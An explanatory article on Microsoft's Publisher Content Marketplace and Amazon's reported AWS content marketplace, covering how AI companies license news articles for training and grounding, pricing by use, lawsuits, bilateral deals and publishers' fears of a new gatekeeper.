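# Microsoft's and Amazon's marketplaces for licensing publishers' content to AI companies

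## How AI companies use publishers' articles, and who was paid before 2026

A content marketplace is a service through which many publishers offer their articles, on stated terms, to many companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) products. Microsoft announced its Publisher Content Marketplace in February 2026, and a few days later the technology news site The Information reported that Amazon was planning a marketplace too. Until then, as Publishers Weekly noted at the time, AI companies that paid for content mostly paid upfront. Usually, one publisher and one AI company negotiated a licence between themselves, known as a bilateral deal, and the AI company paid a flat fee for access, however much it used the content. Publishers were beginning to press for usage-based payment, which rises with how much an AI product uses their work.

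An AI company may train a model on an article, or it may look the article up when a user asks a question. Whether anyone can charge by use depends on which it does.

### Training and grounding

An AI company might copy a regional newspaper's online article about rising mortgage rates and add the text to a training set, a collection that can contain millions or billions of works. Training takes place before a model goes into use and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output for a given input. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, a 2025 report from the U.S. Copyright Office, describes the process. The parameters start as random numbers. The model receives the opening words of a text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). The training software compares this prediction with the actual next token and shifts the parameters slightly to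 make the correct token more probable. It repeats this for every later token in the article and for the rest of the collection.

By the end of training, the mortgage article has made many tiny changes to the model's numbers, and so have all the other texts. The finished model can answer a question about mortgages without the article, and there is no log of how many answers the article influenced. It is also hard to say how much including the article improved the model. The U.S. Copyright Office treats it as an open question how much data a developer needs and how much a model gains from more. A licence could charge for each new model that a company trains on the archive, but the fee would still be for access, so the newspaper would receive the same amount however many answers its reporting influenced.

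Grounding happens later, when the model is in use. If someone asks a chatbot whether to fix their mortgage rate now or wait, the system searches for relevant pages, fetches the newspaper's article and copies it into the prompt, the text that the model receives, next to the question. The model then generates an answer from both. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A law firm's summary of the Copyright Office report, Mondaq's *Copyright Office Stakes Out Position on Use of Works for AI Training*, describes the same process and adds that, in the office's view, it may also infringe copyright.

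If 5,000 people ask about mortgages that week, the system may use the article 5,000 times. Its software can record each use, which makes it possible to charge per use. At a hypothetical rate of $10 per thousand uses (advertisers call a price per thousand a CPM), the newspaper would earn $50.

Counting uses is more complicated than in the example. A system might fetch ten articles for one question, use three of them and link to one, so the contract has to define what counts as a use. The AI company also holds most of the records. The newspaper's server logs a visit each time a program fetches the page, but an AI company can fetch the page once, store it and use the stored copy for many answers. A publisher that wants to be paid per use therefore depends on figures from the buyer, or from whoever runs the system between them.

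### Crawlers and robots.txt

Both uses usually begin with a crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically and copies them. Search engines build their indexes this way. In 1994 Martijn Koster devised robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the crawlers that may visit and the pages they may see. *RFC 9309*, the internet standard that now defines the format, states that its rules are "not a form of access authorization". Crawlers can ignore the file, so a website that wants to block them needs a login or some other security measure.

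AI companies have given their crawlers separate names so that publishers can treat training and grounding differently. OpenAI runs GPTBot to collect text that may go into training and OAI-SearchBot to find pages for ChatGPT's search answers. A newspaper that wants to appear in those answers but keep its text out of training can allow OAI-SearchBot and disallow GPTBot in its robots.txt file, and Search Engine World gives the lines to use. A third program, ChatGPT-User, visits a page when a user's question requires it. OpenAI warns that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to these visits because a user initiates them. Its documentation placed all three programs under robots.txt until 9 December 2025, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. Robots.txt therefore gives publishers the least control over live visits, although these are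 the easiest use for them to count in their own server logs.

A newer signal is meant to make it simpler for publishers to refuse training. In late October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI said they would honour a shared robots.txt entry that sites can use to keep their text out of all four companies' training. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes the effort as voluntary and says the company will implement it in the coming months. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) notes that the proposal has no official standing with the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets such standards, and offers no matching entry for search. The task force's working group is still arguing over how to define grounding and related uses. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports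 that Google will also apply the entry to grounding for Gemini, its AI model, which goes beyond what the wording suggests. A publisher that meant only to protect its archive from training would then also drop out of Gemini's grounded answers.

### Copies in return for visits

For decades, publishers let search engines copy their pages because they got readers in return. A search engine showed a headline and a line or two of text and sent readers to the publisher's site, where the publisher could earn money from advertising, subscriptions or sales. Microsoft's *Building Toward a Sustainable Content Economy for the Agentic Web* (2026) calls this an "implicit value exchange". Doug Leeds, co-founder of the licensing organisation Really Simple Licensing, described it to the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, as an implied contract. Nobody signed an agreement, but the arrangement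 lasted because both sides gained from it.

A grounded answer uses the copy to reply in the chat window. The person who asked about mortgages gets the new rate, the date it takes effect and a comparison of the options there, and may have no reason to open the newspaper's page. The newspaper has paid the reporter and served the page to the crawler, but if the person doesn't visit, it loses any income the visit would have brought. Links under the answer bring back some visits. In a Reuters Institute survey, a third of users said they consistently click through to the sources of AI answers in search, and 28% said they rarely or never do. These are self-reports, which are weaker evidence than a count of visits, but they suggest that a link under an answer is a poor substitute for a search result.

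The problem is hardest with Google, because the same company runs the search engine that sends readers to publishers and the AI that summarizes their articles. Its AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that appear above the search results. Penske Media, which owns Variety and Rolling Stone, sued Google in September 2025 and complained that it could not keep its articles out of the summaries while still appearing normally in search. Google replied that it sends billions of clicks to websites every day and that AI Overviews spread them over a greater variety of sites, according to the British trade publication Press Gazette. Even if both of Google's claims are true, a particular publisher could still lose readers, and Google did not address Penske's complaint about choice.

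### Lawsuits and bilateral deals

Between 2023 and 2025, publishers responded by suing AI companies or signing deals with them. Publishers suing one AI company sometimes sign with another, according to the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), which gives the New York Times as its example.

The American newspaper litigation began in December 2023, when the Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft. The case depends on fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission. By the end of May 2026, Press Gazette had counted around a dozen claims against OpenAI and around six against Perplexity, a company whose product answers questions from web pages. The complaints have changed with the technology. When the Times first sued, the argument was largely about training, according to *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price* (Pachal, 2026). In February 2025, a group of publishers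 that included Condé Nast, The Atlantic and Vox Media sued the Canadian company Cohere over both training and the retrieval of current articles. That August, the Japanese newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun sued Perplexity over answers alone. It alleged that Perplexity had taken 119,467 of its articles in about five months and sought damages of ¥16,500 (about £83) for each, a figure that doesn't show what a willing buyer would pay.

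The lawsuits also help explain why so few companies bought training data on regular terms. Pachal argues that nobody wants to build a system for paying for something that a court may soon declare free. The companies that did sign licenses gained some protection if courts ruled the other way. When OpenAI licensed the Associated Press's archive in 2023, one professor noted that the company could keep using that text even if it lost other cases and had to delete training data.

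Press Gazette records the terms of four early deals as follows.

| Date | Parties | Reported payment | What the deal covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Associated Press and OpenAI | Not disclosed | Training, on an archive that goes back to 1985 |
| May 2024 | Informa and Microsoft | More than $10m at first, then three annual payments | Access to academic and specialist content to improve AI systems |
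| May 2024 | News Corp and OpenAI | More than $250m over five years | Training and answers to users |
| May 2025 | Le Monde and Perplexity | Not disclosed | Answers with links, no training |

The reported value of News Corp's deal with OpenAI became the industry's benchmark, but it is uncertain. Neither company disclosed the terms. The figure came from the Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, and an Associated Press report in The Minnesota Star Tribune, *OpenAI to start using news content from News Corp*, says only that the deal could be worth that much. The sum also includes credits for using OpenAI's technology, according to The Japan Times (2024). At face value, the deal averages $50 million a year. OpenAI reportedly offered other news organisations $1 million to $5 million a year for training rights, at most a tenth as much.

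Smaller schemes for paying publishers by use existed before the marketplaces. In July 2024 Perplexity launched a programme that promised publishers a share of advertising revenue whenever an answer referred to their work. ProRata, a start-up that builds an AI search tool on licensed articles, estimates how much each source contributed to an answer and passes on half of the revenue. Both schemes pay for the use of articles in answers, where use can be measured, and each scheme's payments depend on what a single company's product earns.

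### The arithmetic of separate contracts

Bilateral deals went mainly to large or famous publishers. Madhav Chinnappa, a consultant who spent more than a decade at Google, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appears to sign one licence per country, usually with the biggest publisher. That fits France, where OpenAI signed with Le Monde, better than the United States, where it signed with several large or famous publishers, including News Corp, Hearst, Condé Nast, Vox Media and The Atlantic.

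The number of contracts that separate deals require explains much of this. If 1,000 publishers each signed with 100 buyers (companies that pay to use publishers' content in an AI product), they would need 100,000 contracts. If each publisher and buyer signed once with a marketplace instead, they would need 1,100. With twice as many publishers and buyers, the totals would be 400,000 separate contracts or 2,200 with a marketplace. The totals for separate contracts are upper limits, because many pairs would not want to trade, such as a fishing magazine and a maker of legal software.

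A contract also takes much the same legal work whether the licence is worth thousands or millions. If negotiating one costs each side $20,000, the expense is negligible in a deal worth $50 million a year. But an AI company has no reason to negotiate with a local newspaper whose articles are worth $5,000 a year to it, and the newspaper could not afford to negotiate either. The smaller publishers that did get deals before 2026 often got them through standard terms. Perplexity's programme included independent titles such as Gear Patrol and DPReview alongside the Los Angeles Times, and ProRata had signed more than 500 publications by June 2025.

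A start-up that wants reliable news in its product can't pay publishers as much as OpenAI does or negotiate with hundreds of them one by one. It can instead buy from data brokers, which copy websites on a large scale and resell the results. Pachal cites an estimate that this trade is worth about $1 billion. Very little of that money reaches the newsrooms that produced the text.

Publishers could in principle reduce the number of contracts by bargaining as a group. IAC, then the parent company of the magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith, tried to assemble such a coalition. It collapsed over what CJR, quoting the news site Axios, called "conflicting business incentives", and in May 2024 Dotdash Meredith signed with OpenAI on its own. The U.S. Copyright Office still saw promise in collective licensing, which it thought could reduce thousands or even millions of transactions to a manageable number.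 Microsoft said it opened a marketplace for a similar reason, to avoid a separate agreement between every publisher and every AI builder.

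## Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace

Microsoft runs the Publisher Content Marketplace and is also its first buyer, for its AI assistant Copilot. The marketplace still appears to be small. Yahoo is the only outside buyer publicly named so far, and in late October 2026 *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* (Pachal, 2026) still described Microsoft as testing a pay-per-use model.

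### From a slide in Monaco to a pilot

Microsoft had deals with a few publishers before it planned a marketplace. Cloud Wars says Microsoft planned to pay Reuters, Axel Springer, Hearst Magazines, the USA Today Network and the Financial Times for material in Copilot Daily, a news summary in its Copilot assistant. In September 2025, Sara Fischer and Kerry Flynn of Axios reported that Microsoft was discussing a broader plan with US publishers. TipRanks, which relayed the story, said their sources were publishing executives who knew of the plan.

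Microsoft presented the idea for the marketplace to a group of publishers at a partner meeting in Monaco. One slide read "You deserve to be paid on the quality of your IP" (intellectual property), according to The Decoder's *Microsoft reportedly plans AI content marketplace for select publishers*. Copilot would be the first buyer, and other AI products could follow. There was no launch date, and Microsoft had yet to settle the tools, policies and prices. The New York Times was suing Microsoft for copyright infringement at the time.

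Tim Frank, Microsoft's corporate vice president for AI monetization, publicly announced the marketplace on 3 February 2026. He named seven US publishers that had spent several months helping to design it: the Associated Press, Business Insider, Condé Nast, Hearst Magazines, People Inc. (formerly Dotdash Meredith), USA Today Co. and Vox Media. He said there were others but did not name them. Publishers Weekly noted that the list included no book publishers.

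At least five of the seven already had a licence with OpenAI, and two of them, Condé Nast and Vox Media, had sued Cohere a year earlier. These publishers have lawyers and bargaining experience. Frank promised that the marketplace would serve publishers of all sizes, but a pilot with these seven can't show whether it works for a local newspaper too small for any AI company to negotiate with. Other publishers could register through an interest form. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Publisher Content Marketplace* (2026) relayed a description of the project as "early-stage".

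Axios' *Microsoft wants to build the infrastructure behind the AI internet* (2026), the latest detailed account, reported in April that more publishers, brands and partners were signing on and that Frank said Microsoft was talking with other AI companies. It gave no names or numbers for either group. AdNews' *Nine closes AI content deal with Microsoft* (2026) reports that Microsoft licensed articles from the Australian publisher Nine in July for use in Copilot, though it is unclear whether that deal runs through the marketplace.

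By early December 2026, Microsoft did not appear to have announced a standard contract, a European launch or a second outside buyer, or to have published a total for payments to publishers. Most of the available detail about how the marketplace works comes from Frank's announcement and one interview with his colleague Nikhil Kolar, both from early 2026. They described a mix of working features and plans.

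### Articles for answers rather than training

In Microsoft's announcement, Frank wrote that AI builders would license content for "specific grounding scenarios", and the experiments he described used licensed articles to ground some of Copilot's responses. He did not mention training. The Bridge Chronicle's *Microsoft Launches Pilot AI Content Marketplace* cites the announcement but incorrectly states that developers license articles "to train their models". Search Engine Land's *Microsoft launches Publisher Content Marketplace for AI licensing* correctly reports that publishers get paid when an AI system grounds an answer in their work.

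The error matters because selling content for grounding gives a publisher advantages that selling it for training doesn't. The publisher can charge by use only for grounding, and it can keep selling new content for that purpose. If a newspaper withdraws from the marketplace, buyers stop receiving its new reporting, and their answers about current events may get worse. A newspaper that has sold its archive for training has much less to withhold, because the developer can't easily remove the text from a finished model.

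Frank did not rule out training either. The contracts with the pilot publishers are confidential, and a publisher that defines its own terms could presumably permit training. There is no public evidence that any of them has.

### How an article reaches Copilot

Kolar, a vice president at Microsoft AI, explained in Digiday's *Nikhil Kolar, vp Microsoft AI scales its ‘click-to-sign’ publisher AI content marketplace* that a publisher has to establish which parts of an article it has the right to sell before it can license the article. A magazine may own the text of a travel article but have licensed the photograph under terms that don't let it resell the picture to an AI company. The magazine then has to remove the photograph and send only the text. Kolar said much of the pilot's first phase went into getting this process to work.

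Clearing rights could require a newspaper to remove whole articles. Many local papers print stories from the Associated Press, which also sells through the marketplace. If both offered the same story, a buyer might pay for it twice, or the paper might collect money that belongs to the agency. Kolar did not explain how the system handles duplicates.

The publisher also sets terms for the remaining content. Kolar said that Microsoft had asked the pilot publishers which usage rights they would grant, which settings they wanted to control and which restrictions they needed. Neither he nor Frank listed the options, so it is unclear whether a financial newspaper could, for example, hold back an article for its first day or refuse to supply a rival's news app.

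During the pilot, Microsoft negotiated a separate contract with each publisher. Kolar called this unworkable at scale, since the marketplace would not be low-friction if every newcomer had to spend three months negotiating. Microsoft wants to replace these talks with a "click-to-sign" contract, a standard agreement that a publisher accepts online. MSN, the company's news portal, where Kolar used to have a senior role, also negotiated every contract at first. It later switched to a standard contract and now carries 18,000 brands.

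Contracts for MSN are simpler, however, because Microsoft shows the articles on its own portal and the contract only has to cover what one company does with them. A marketplace contract has to cover a search engine that quotes a paragraph to millions of people, a bank whose internal assistant reads the full article for 50 analysts, and an app that doesn't exist yet. When Kolar spoke to Digiday, Microsoft had not finished the American contracts. It had begun talking to European publishers about theirs, which he expected would need to be different.

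A standard contract also limits what Frank's phrase "publisher-defined licensing terms" can mean. If a publisher can accept the agreement with one click, Microsoft has already written nearly all of it, and the publisher can define only the terms it leaves open.

Microsoft is building a feature that Kolar called "bring-your-own-license" for large publishers that have already agreed a price with an AI company. A publisher with a flat-fee deal could keep that deal and use the marketplace only to deliver its articles. The AI company would then need only one technical connection for all its suppliers, including those whose licences it had negotiated elsewhere. The feature gives Microsoft a way to attract famous titles without reopening their contracts, and those titles could bring in buyers.

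The consumer version of Copilot and the version that companies use within Microsoft 365 both receive the licensed articles. In the longer term, Kolar wants to let anyone who builds an AI agent buy content through the marketplace, whether or not they use Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. He also wants sellers other than news publishers. Axios gave map data, product catalogues and health information as examples of what the marketplace could offer.

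Publishers get reports on how buyers use their work. Kolar presented these reports as a guide to what to publish as well as a record of use. For example, a parenting magazine could commission more tests of child car seats after learning that they contribute to thousands of answers, while its celebrity interviews contribute to almost none.

Payments are also based on the reports, so publishers have to trust Microsoft. When Copilot uses an article, Microsoft buys the content, runs the marketplace and writes the report. Neither Frank's announcement nor Kolar's interview mentions an outside audit, although individual contracts may provide for one.

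Publishers can check payments themselves under some other schemes. *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) describes a guide to how AI companies pay, from Prebid, an advertising-technology organisation. If a website charges a crawler for every page it fetches, each charge matches a request in the website's own logs. However, the buyer pays nothing more when it uses a saved copy of the page to produce further answers.

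### "Pay for demonstrated value"

Digiday asked Kolar whether publishers earned money per query, per token or in some other way. He replied that Microsoft was still working through the possible models, starting from the principle of paying for "demonstrated value". He explained that a buyer would pay much more for an irreplaceable source that helps a user make an important decision than for one that gives the score of a game.

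Hundreds of websites publish the score, so a buyer has no reason to pay any one of them much. A magazine that has crash-tested 30 child car seats can charge more, because a buyer can't get the results from anyone else. Suppose a shopping app earns an average of $2 from an answer that uses the tests and $1.50 from one that uses free reviews. The app would pay at most the 50-cent difference for the tests, however much they cost to run.

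This principle would divide publishers sharply. Pachal cites an argument by the media analyst Brian Morrissey that most content isn't unique enough to command a price: even if a website has the world's best enchilada recipe, the AI only needs one. Microsoft seems to accept at least the lower end of this scale. Axios reported that the company was working on standards for which information anyone may use for free, such as the time of sunset. (Axios called this "fair use information", although copyright doesn't protect bare facts in the first place.)

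The principle is hard to apply to news. If a newspaper spends six months uncovering a fraud, its report has no substitute on the morning it appears. By the afternoon, dozens of sites have rewritten the findings, and an AI product can answer most questions from their versions. If the price depended on the alternatives available when a user asks, the newspaper would earn a high price for a few hours, and then the price would fall towards that of a widely available fact, such as a sports score. It is unknown whether Microsoft's model would work this way, but any version of it would need a rule for facts that one publisher uncovered and others repeated.

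Pricing each answer by its value also makes the monthly bill hard to forecast, particularly for a small company, and Kolar acknowledged that buyers need to know what they will end up paying. A single price for everything would be easy to forecast, but buyers would overpay for scores and underpay for crash tests. Kolar said the system was "extremely complex", that it needed some simplicity, and that the pricing might change after launch.

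A contract that sets a price per use also has to define what counts as a use. In his October article on metering, Pachal reports that AirOps, a company that studies how pages perform in AI search, researched more than 548,000 pages and found that only about 15% of what ChatGPT retrieves ends up in its answers. At a hypothetical $10 per thousand uses, a publisher whose pages were retrieved a million times would earn $10,000 if the contract counted every retrieval, but $1,500 if it counted only the pages that ended up in answers and the same ratio held. The ratio for Copilot may well be different.

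Counting citations would be simplest, since users can see them, but it would miss part of what sources contribute. Pachal cites a study of 1.4 million prompts by the search-data company Ahrefs, which found that ChatGPT relies heavily on Reddit for background on topics but rarely credits it. Axios described the marketplace as paying publishers for citations, while Frank wrote more loosely that publishers would receive payment "on delivered value". These could be two descriptions of one system. If they aren't, a publisher whose articles mostly inform answers without being cited would earn very different amounts under each.

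Pachal raises another problem that counting use more accurately would not solve. A company whose app answers questions wants to pay only for the articles the app uses. A company that builds an index for such apps benefits from having as many articles as possible, including ones that nobody needs today. Microsoft does both, since it runs Copilot and the Bing search engine. If publishers are paid only by use, they earn nothing for keeping 40 years of reporting available until someone asks about it.

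Frank told Axios that Microsoft would charge a low technology fee for access to its services and take no cut of transactions. Axios did not report the amount or say whether buyers, sellers or both would pay. For small publishers, the form of the fee could matter as much as its size. A 10% commission on monthly sales of $500 would be $50 and would fall if sales fell, while a fixed monthly fee of $50 would take all the revenue in a month with sales of $50.

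### Yahoo as buyer and seller

On 27 January 2026, Yahoo launched Scout, the AI answer engine for which it buys content (Yahoo, 2026). A beta version is available to Yahoo's nearly 250 million US users. Scout's main model is Anthropic's Claude, and it draws on Yahoo's own articles and data. For other sources, it queries Bing through Microsoft's grounding API, which lets other companies' software search the open web for material to use in answers. Every response includes citations and links within the text, which Yahoo's chief executive, Jim Lanzone, presented as a way to send readers back to publishers, according to Axios' *Yahoo launches AI answer engine, Scout* (2026).

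Yahoo said on the same day that it was joining Microsoft's pilot. Kolar told Digiday that Yahoo "may be" a buyer, and Frank wrote on 3 February that Microsoft was beginning to bring it in as one. By the middle of the month, Digiday's *Media Briefing* described Yahoo as the first outside buyer and said that Yahoo also sells its own content through the marketplace.

The same article has the only public description of how payment works in an actual purchase, from one anonymous source familiar with Yahoo's role. Yahoo pays per thousand uses (a CPM), and publishers receive a share of what it pays. At a hypothetical CPM of $10, two million uses would cost Yahoo $20,000. If the publishers' share were 80%, they would divide $16,000. The source did not give the actual price or share, or explain what Yahoo counts as a use.

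This account seems to conflict with Frank's statement in April that Microsoft would take no cut. If publishers receive only a share of Yahoo's payment, someone else keeps the rest. The source may have been thinking of the technology fee, or may have meant that the publishers split the whole payment among themselves. Microsoft may also have changed the terms between February and April. One anonymous source and Frank's statement of intent are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

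A CPM also seems at odds with paying for demonstrated value, because every use has the same price. The two would be compatible if the CPM varied with the content, for example $1 per thousand uses for match reports and $40 for product tests. Advertising rates already vary this way, with advertisers paying far more to reach people shopping for a mortgage than people reading a horoscope.

Yahoo's participation is only weak evidence that outside companies want what the marketplace sells. Scout already depended on Bing, so Yahoo was a Microsoft customer before it bought any articles. Yahoo is also a seller, so it benefits if the marketplace succeeds. Purchases by an AI company with its own crawler and no other ties to Microsoft would be stronger evidence, because that company might otherwise copy the material for free.

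Such a company also has cheap alternatives. Pachal reports that Exa, one of the data brokers that resell web pages, charges $1 for every 1,000 pages of full text. Scout itself can find open web pages through Bing's API. A marketplace licence is therefore worth most for material that brokers and search engines can't easily supply. Frank emphasised that much authoritative content sits behind paywalls or in specialised archives. For a free news site with no paywall, a buyer's reason to pay is mainly legal and depends on how the courts rule on fair use.

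Yahoo has shown that it will pay for content through more than one channel. In November 2026 it became the first company to take a licence from a rival collective, according to *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026).

### Whether licensed content improves answers

Microsoft has told buyers that paying for content makes their products better. Frank wrote that the company's own testing with Copilot "shows that premium content meaningfully improves response quality", but he did not describe the test. Kolar said that with premium content, Microsoft had seen "a marked improvement" in how often users' sessions succeeded and in the number of clicks and citations. Neither Frank nor Kolar gave figures.

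The improvement is difficult to interpret without knowing how Microsoft measured it. A fair test would put the same questions to Copilot with and without the licensed articles, and have people grade the answers without knowing which version produced them. The version without the articles should still be able to search the open web. If Microsoft compared licensed articles with no documents at all, almost any decent web page would have produced a gain, and the result would not show whether premium content is worth paying for.

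Kolar's measures also have weaknesses. The number of citations could rise simply because Copilot has more articles to cite, without its answers becoming more accurate. A click can mean that the answer made the user curious or that it left out what they needed. Session success sounds like a better measure, but Kolar did not define it.

The claim is plausible for some questions. Frank's example was a user asking whether two medications interact, and a good medical reference is probably a better basis for an answer than a forum post. The claim is less plausible for a question about last night's score. James Smith, co-founder of Human Native, a start-up that prepares publishers' content for AI developers, told Digiday that he had seen similar benefits among his clients. He and Microsoft both have content to sell. A publishing executive in the same article thought the marketplaces still had to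 prove their value to companies used to scraping the web for free.

Publishing the results would help Microsoft's marketplace set prices as well as make sales, because the company wants prices to follow demonstrated value. If licensed car-seat tests raise the share of satisfied users from 70% to 71%, a buyer should pay little for them, but if they raise it to 85%, the magazine could ask for much more. At present, Microsoft can see such figures for Copilot, while the magazine can see only what Microsoft includes in its reports.

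### The fear of a new gatekeeper

David Buttle, founder of the consultancy DJB Strategies, told Digiday that if the marketplace succeeded and Microsoft became a gatekeeper, the temptation and the pressure from shareholders to use that position against publishers would be "immense". He pointed to Google, which in his view wore publishers down over decades. He argued that Google could not run AI Overviews as it does if publishers had somewhere else to distribute their work. To prevent a repeat, he wants several competing marketplaces.

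Microsoft has tried to reassure publishers on this point. Frank wrote that participation is voluntary and that publishers set the licensing terms and keep both their editorial independence and ownership of their content. In April he told Axios that Microsoft had no conflicting interests as the operator of a platform.

That last statement is hard to accept as it stands, because Microsoft has a conflict of interest whenever Copilot is the customer. As a buyer, Microsoft wants to pay less for articles. As the marketplace's operator, it designs the pricing model and measures how much each article contributed. It may do both honestly, and it needs satisfied publishers for the marketplace to grow.

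Voluntary participation protects publishers as long as they can leave without losing much income, as they can now. Windows Central's *Microsoft's new 'Publisher Content Marketplace' looks to compensate AI content creators* notes that Copilot is reportedly used less than ChatGPT, and a publisher that left would lose its income from Copilot and Yahoo but could still sell to everyone else. Buttle worries that leaving could become harder. Publishers have always been free to block Google's crawler, but few did once much of their audience came through search. If Microsoft became equally important to publishers' income, they would still be free to leave, but few would be likely to.

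Microsoft would most likely reach that position through its business customers. Windows Central points out that Copilot is mainly used within Microsoft's enterprise products. If banks, law firms and hospitals bought articles through the company that supplies their email and document software, publishers might have few other ways to reach them.

Frank did not say whether Copilot stops using a publisher's freely available articles if the publisher stays out of the marketplace. Bing's index already covers the open web, and its API already supplies pages to Scout. If Copilot keeps using the articles, they will still end up in its answers but the publisher won't be paid, which would resemble Penske's complaint about Google. A publisher with a solid paywall is in a better position because it can withhold its articles until someone pays.

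The promise of publisher-set terms also protects publishers less than it seems to, because Microsoft intends to link payment to its own measure of value and offer most publishers a standard contract. The promise would be strong if publishers could name a price and refuse buyers they disliked. Pachal's view in October 2026 was that buyers set the price in the wider market. A click-to-sign contract lets a small newspaper join without hiring a lawyer, but also leaves it no chance to bargain. If the marketplace grew to the size of MSN, a title that objected to new terms would be one of 18,000, and Microsoft could easily do without it.

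Microsoft once supported a stronger safeguard. In February 2021, it joined Europe's press publishers in calling for arbitration, modelled on an Australian law, to make dominant "gatekeepers" pay fairly for news (Microsoft, 2021). That suggests the company understood that publishers can't rely on negotiation alone when they face a dominant platform. The position also suited Microsoft, which was challenging Google, the dominant search engine. Neither Frank's announcement nor Kolar's interview includes an offer of arbitration over prices in Microsoft's own marketplace.

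Buttle's objection is therefore sound, but the danger it describes will arise only if many more companies start buying. Publishers have the most influence over the rules now, while Microsoft is still writing the standard contract and needs well-known titles to attract buyers. The pilot publishers could ask for outside audits of the usage reports and for a clause that keeps their articles out of Copilot if they leave. Bring-your-own-license may help too, since a publisher that negotiates its licences elsewhere can take them to another marketplace.

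## Amazon's reported marketplace within AWS

David Buttle proposed more marketplaces as the remedy for a dominant Microsoft, and in February 2026 Amazon seemed about to open one. By early December, Amazon had not launched a marketplace for publishers, announced any prices or participants, or said it had dropped the plan. But it had added several ways to sell content through Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud-computing business.

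### The February report

On 9 February, Catherine Perloff and Erin Woo reported in The Information's *Amazon Discusses AI Content Marketplace With Publishers* that Amazon had told publishing executives about its plan for a marketplace where publishers would sell their content to companies that offer AI products. Perloff and Woo cited two people who had spoken with Amazon about the project.

AWS had also circulated slides that mentioned a content marketplace, ahead of a publishers' conference in New York the next day. The slides described products that publishers could use in their own businesses. AWS grouped the marketplace with Bedrock, through which developers rent AI models, and Quick Suite, a set of AI tools for office work, according to Babu's *Amazon plans to launch AI content marketplace, The Information reports* (2026), a Reuters summary of the story.

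This is good evidence that Amazon was discussing a marketplace, but much weaker evidence of what it planned to build. A company may put a product on a slide because the product is nearly ready or to gauge interest. The Reuters summary gives no price, launch date or participating publisher.

Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the report. Its spokesperson said the company had "nothing specific to share" and, in a longer version of the statement in PetaPixel's *Amazon May Launch Marketplace for Publishers to Sell Content to AI Firms* (2026), mentioned long-standing relationships with publishers across AWS, retail, advertising, Alexa (Amazon's voice assistant) and AGI, the group that builds Amazon's own AI models.

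Publishers Weekly took the report to mean that Amazon would announce the marketplace that week. According to Digiday's *Turning scraped content into paid assets*, someone who attended the New York event on 10 February had also expected to hear more, but Amazon announced nothing there.

Publishers mostly liked the idea of an Amazon marketplace. Mark Howard, chief operating officer of Time, told Digiday that publishers needed more ways to sell to AI companies, whether start-ups or large firms ran them. Scott Messer, founder of the consultancy Messer Media, thought Amazon would bring weight to the market but do little about publishers' loss of readers to AI Overviews and ChatGPT.

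### What AWS has launched since

The closest thing to the reported marketplace was Data-as-a-Service, a product type that covers datasets and licensed content. AWS added it to AWS Marketplace, its existing online store where companies buy other firms' software and pay for it on their AWS bill. Haranas reported the addition in *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026), which covers the conference AWS held in Las Vegas from 30 November to 3 December 2026.

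Julia Chen, an AWS vice president, explained to Haranas how it works. A provider lists its data, and a customer finds it, subscribes and pays through AWS. AWS checks who is entitled to the data, meters its use and bills customers, who can pay as they go. The provider keeps the data on its own systems and chooses how to deliver it, for example through a live feed or a connection between the two companies' software.

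A newspaper could presumably sell its articles to AI companies through Data-as-a-Service, which is roughly what Perloff and Woo's sources had described, so the product may be the February plan. But Chen spoke about data providers in general, and it would also suit a company that sells weather records or share prices. Haranas names no publisher that sells through it and does not connect it with the earlier report.

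There was little sign of a separate publishers' marketplace in the months before the conference either. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026), a mid-October summary of recent deals and lawsuits for Press Gazette, included new agreements with Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta, but no Amazon marketplace.

### Twelve cents an article

Some publishers' work is already on AWS Marketplace. The listing *ADWEEK, Enriched Content for your AI Applications via SimpleFeed MCP* offers articles and videos from ADWEEK, a magazine about the advertising business. The seller is SimpleFeed, which prepares publishers' content for AI products. A developer accepts the licence with a click, receives a key and connects its software to SimpleFeed's search tool. SimpleFeed charges $0.12 the first time it delivers each article.

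This price rises with the number of different articles a buyer takes, but not with the number of answers it bases on them. Suppose an app for advertising agencies takes 500 articles for $60. That works out to $3 per thousand uses if the app uses them 20,000 times in total, or $120 per thousand if it uses each article only once. A publisher selling on these terms would want buyers whose users ask many different questions, since a buyer with a thousand users asking about the same article would pay 12 cents.

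The licence covers training as well as grounding, so a developer could also train a model on the same 500 articles at no extra charge, unless SimpleFeed's full licence agreement limits this. At Exa's rate for web pages, 500 pages would cost 50 cents. ADWEEK's articles cost 120 times as much, but the higher price includes cleared rights.

It is unclear how many developers think that is worth paying for. The ADWEEK listing has no customer reviews. Neither does *SimpleFeed MCP Free, Discover Premium Content for your AI Applications*, a free AWS listing that lets developers search summaries from hundreds of publishers before they buy. Companies often buy software without reviewing it, so the lack of reviews reveals little about sales, and no sales figures are public.

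AWS can therefore sell articles to AI developers without building anything new. The ADWEEK listing lacks a large group of publishers on common terms and a known set of buyers, so a dedicated marketplace would have to add both.

### Customers with an account

AWS's main advantage in finding those buyers is that many of them are already its customers. A bank that builds an assistant on Bedrock has already approved AWS as a supplier, agreed a contract and set a budget. If it wants articles from a financial newspaper, it would normally have to approve the newspaper as another supplier and negotiate with it. Chen told Haranas that Data-as-a-Service was meant to remove this delay. The bank would still have to accept the newspaper's licence, but the charge would appear on its usual AWS bill.

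That matters most for small sales, which can't cover the cost of a negotiation. AWS also allows private offers, in which a seller agrees on terms with one customer, so a large publisher could negotiate its own price and leave the billing to AWS. Microsoft is building its bring-your-own-license feature for such publishers.

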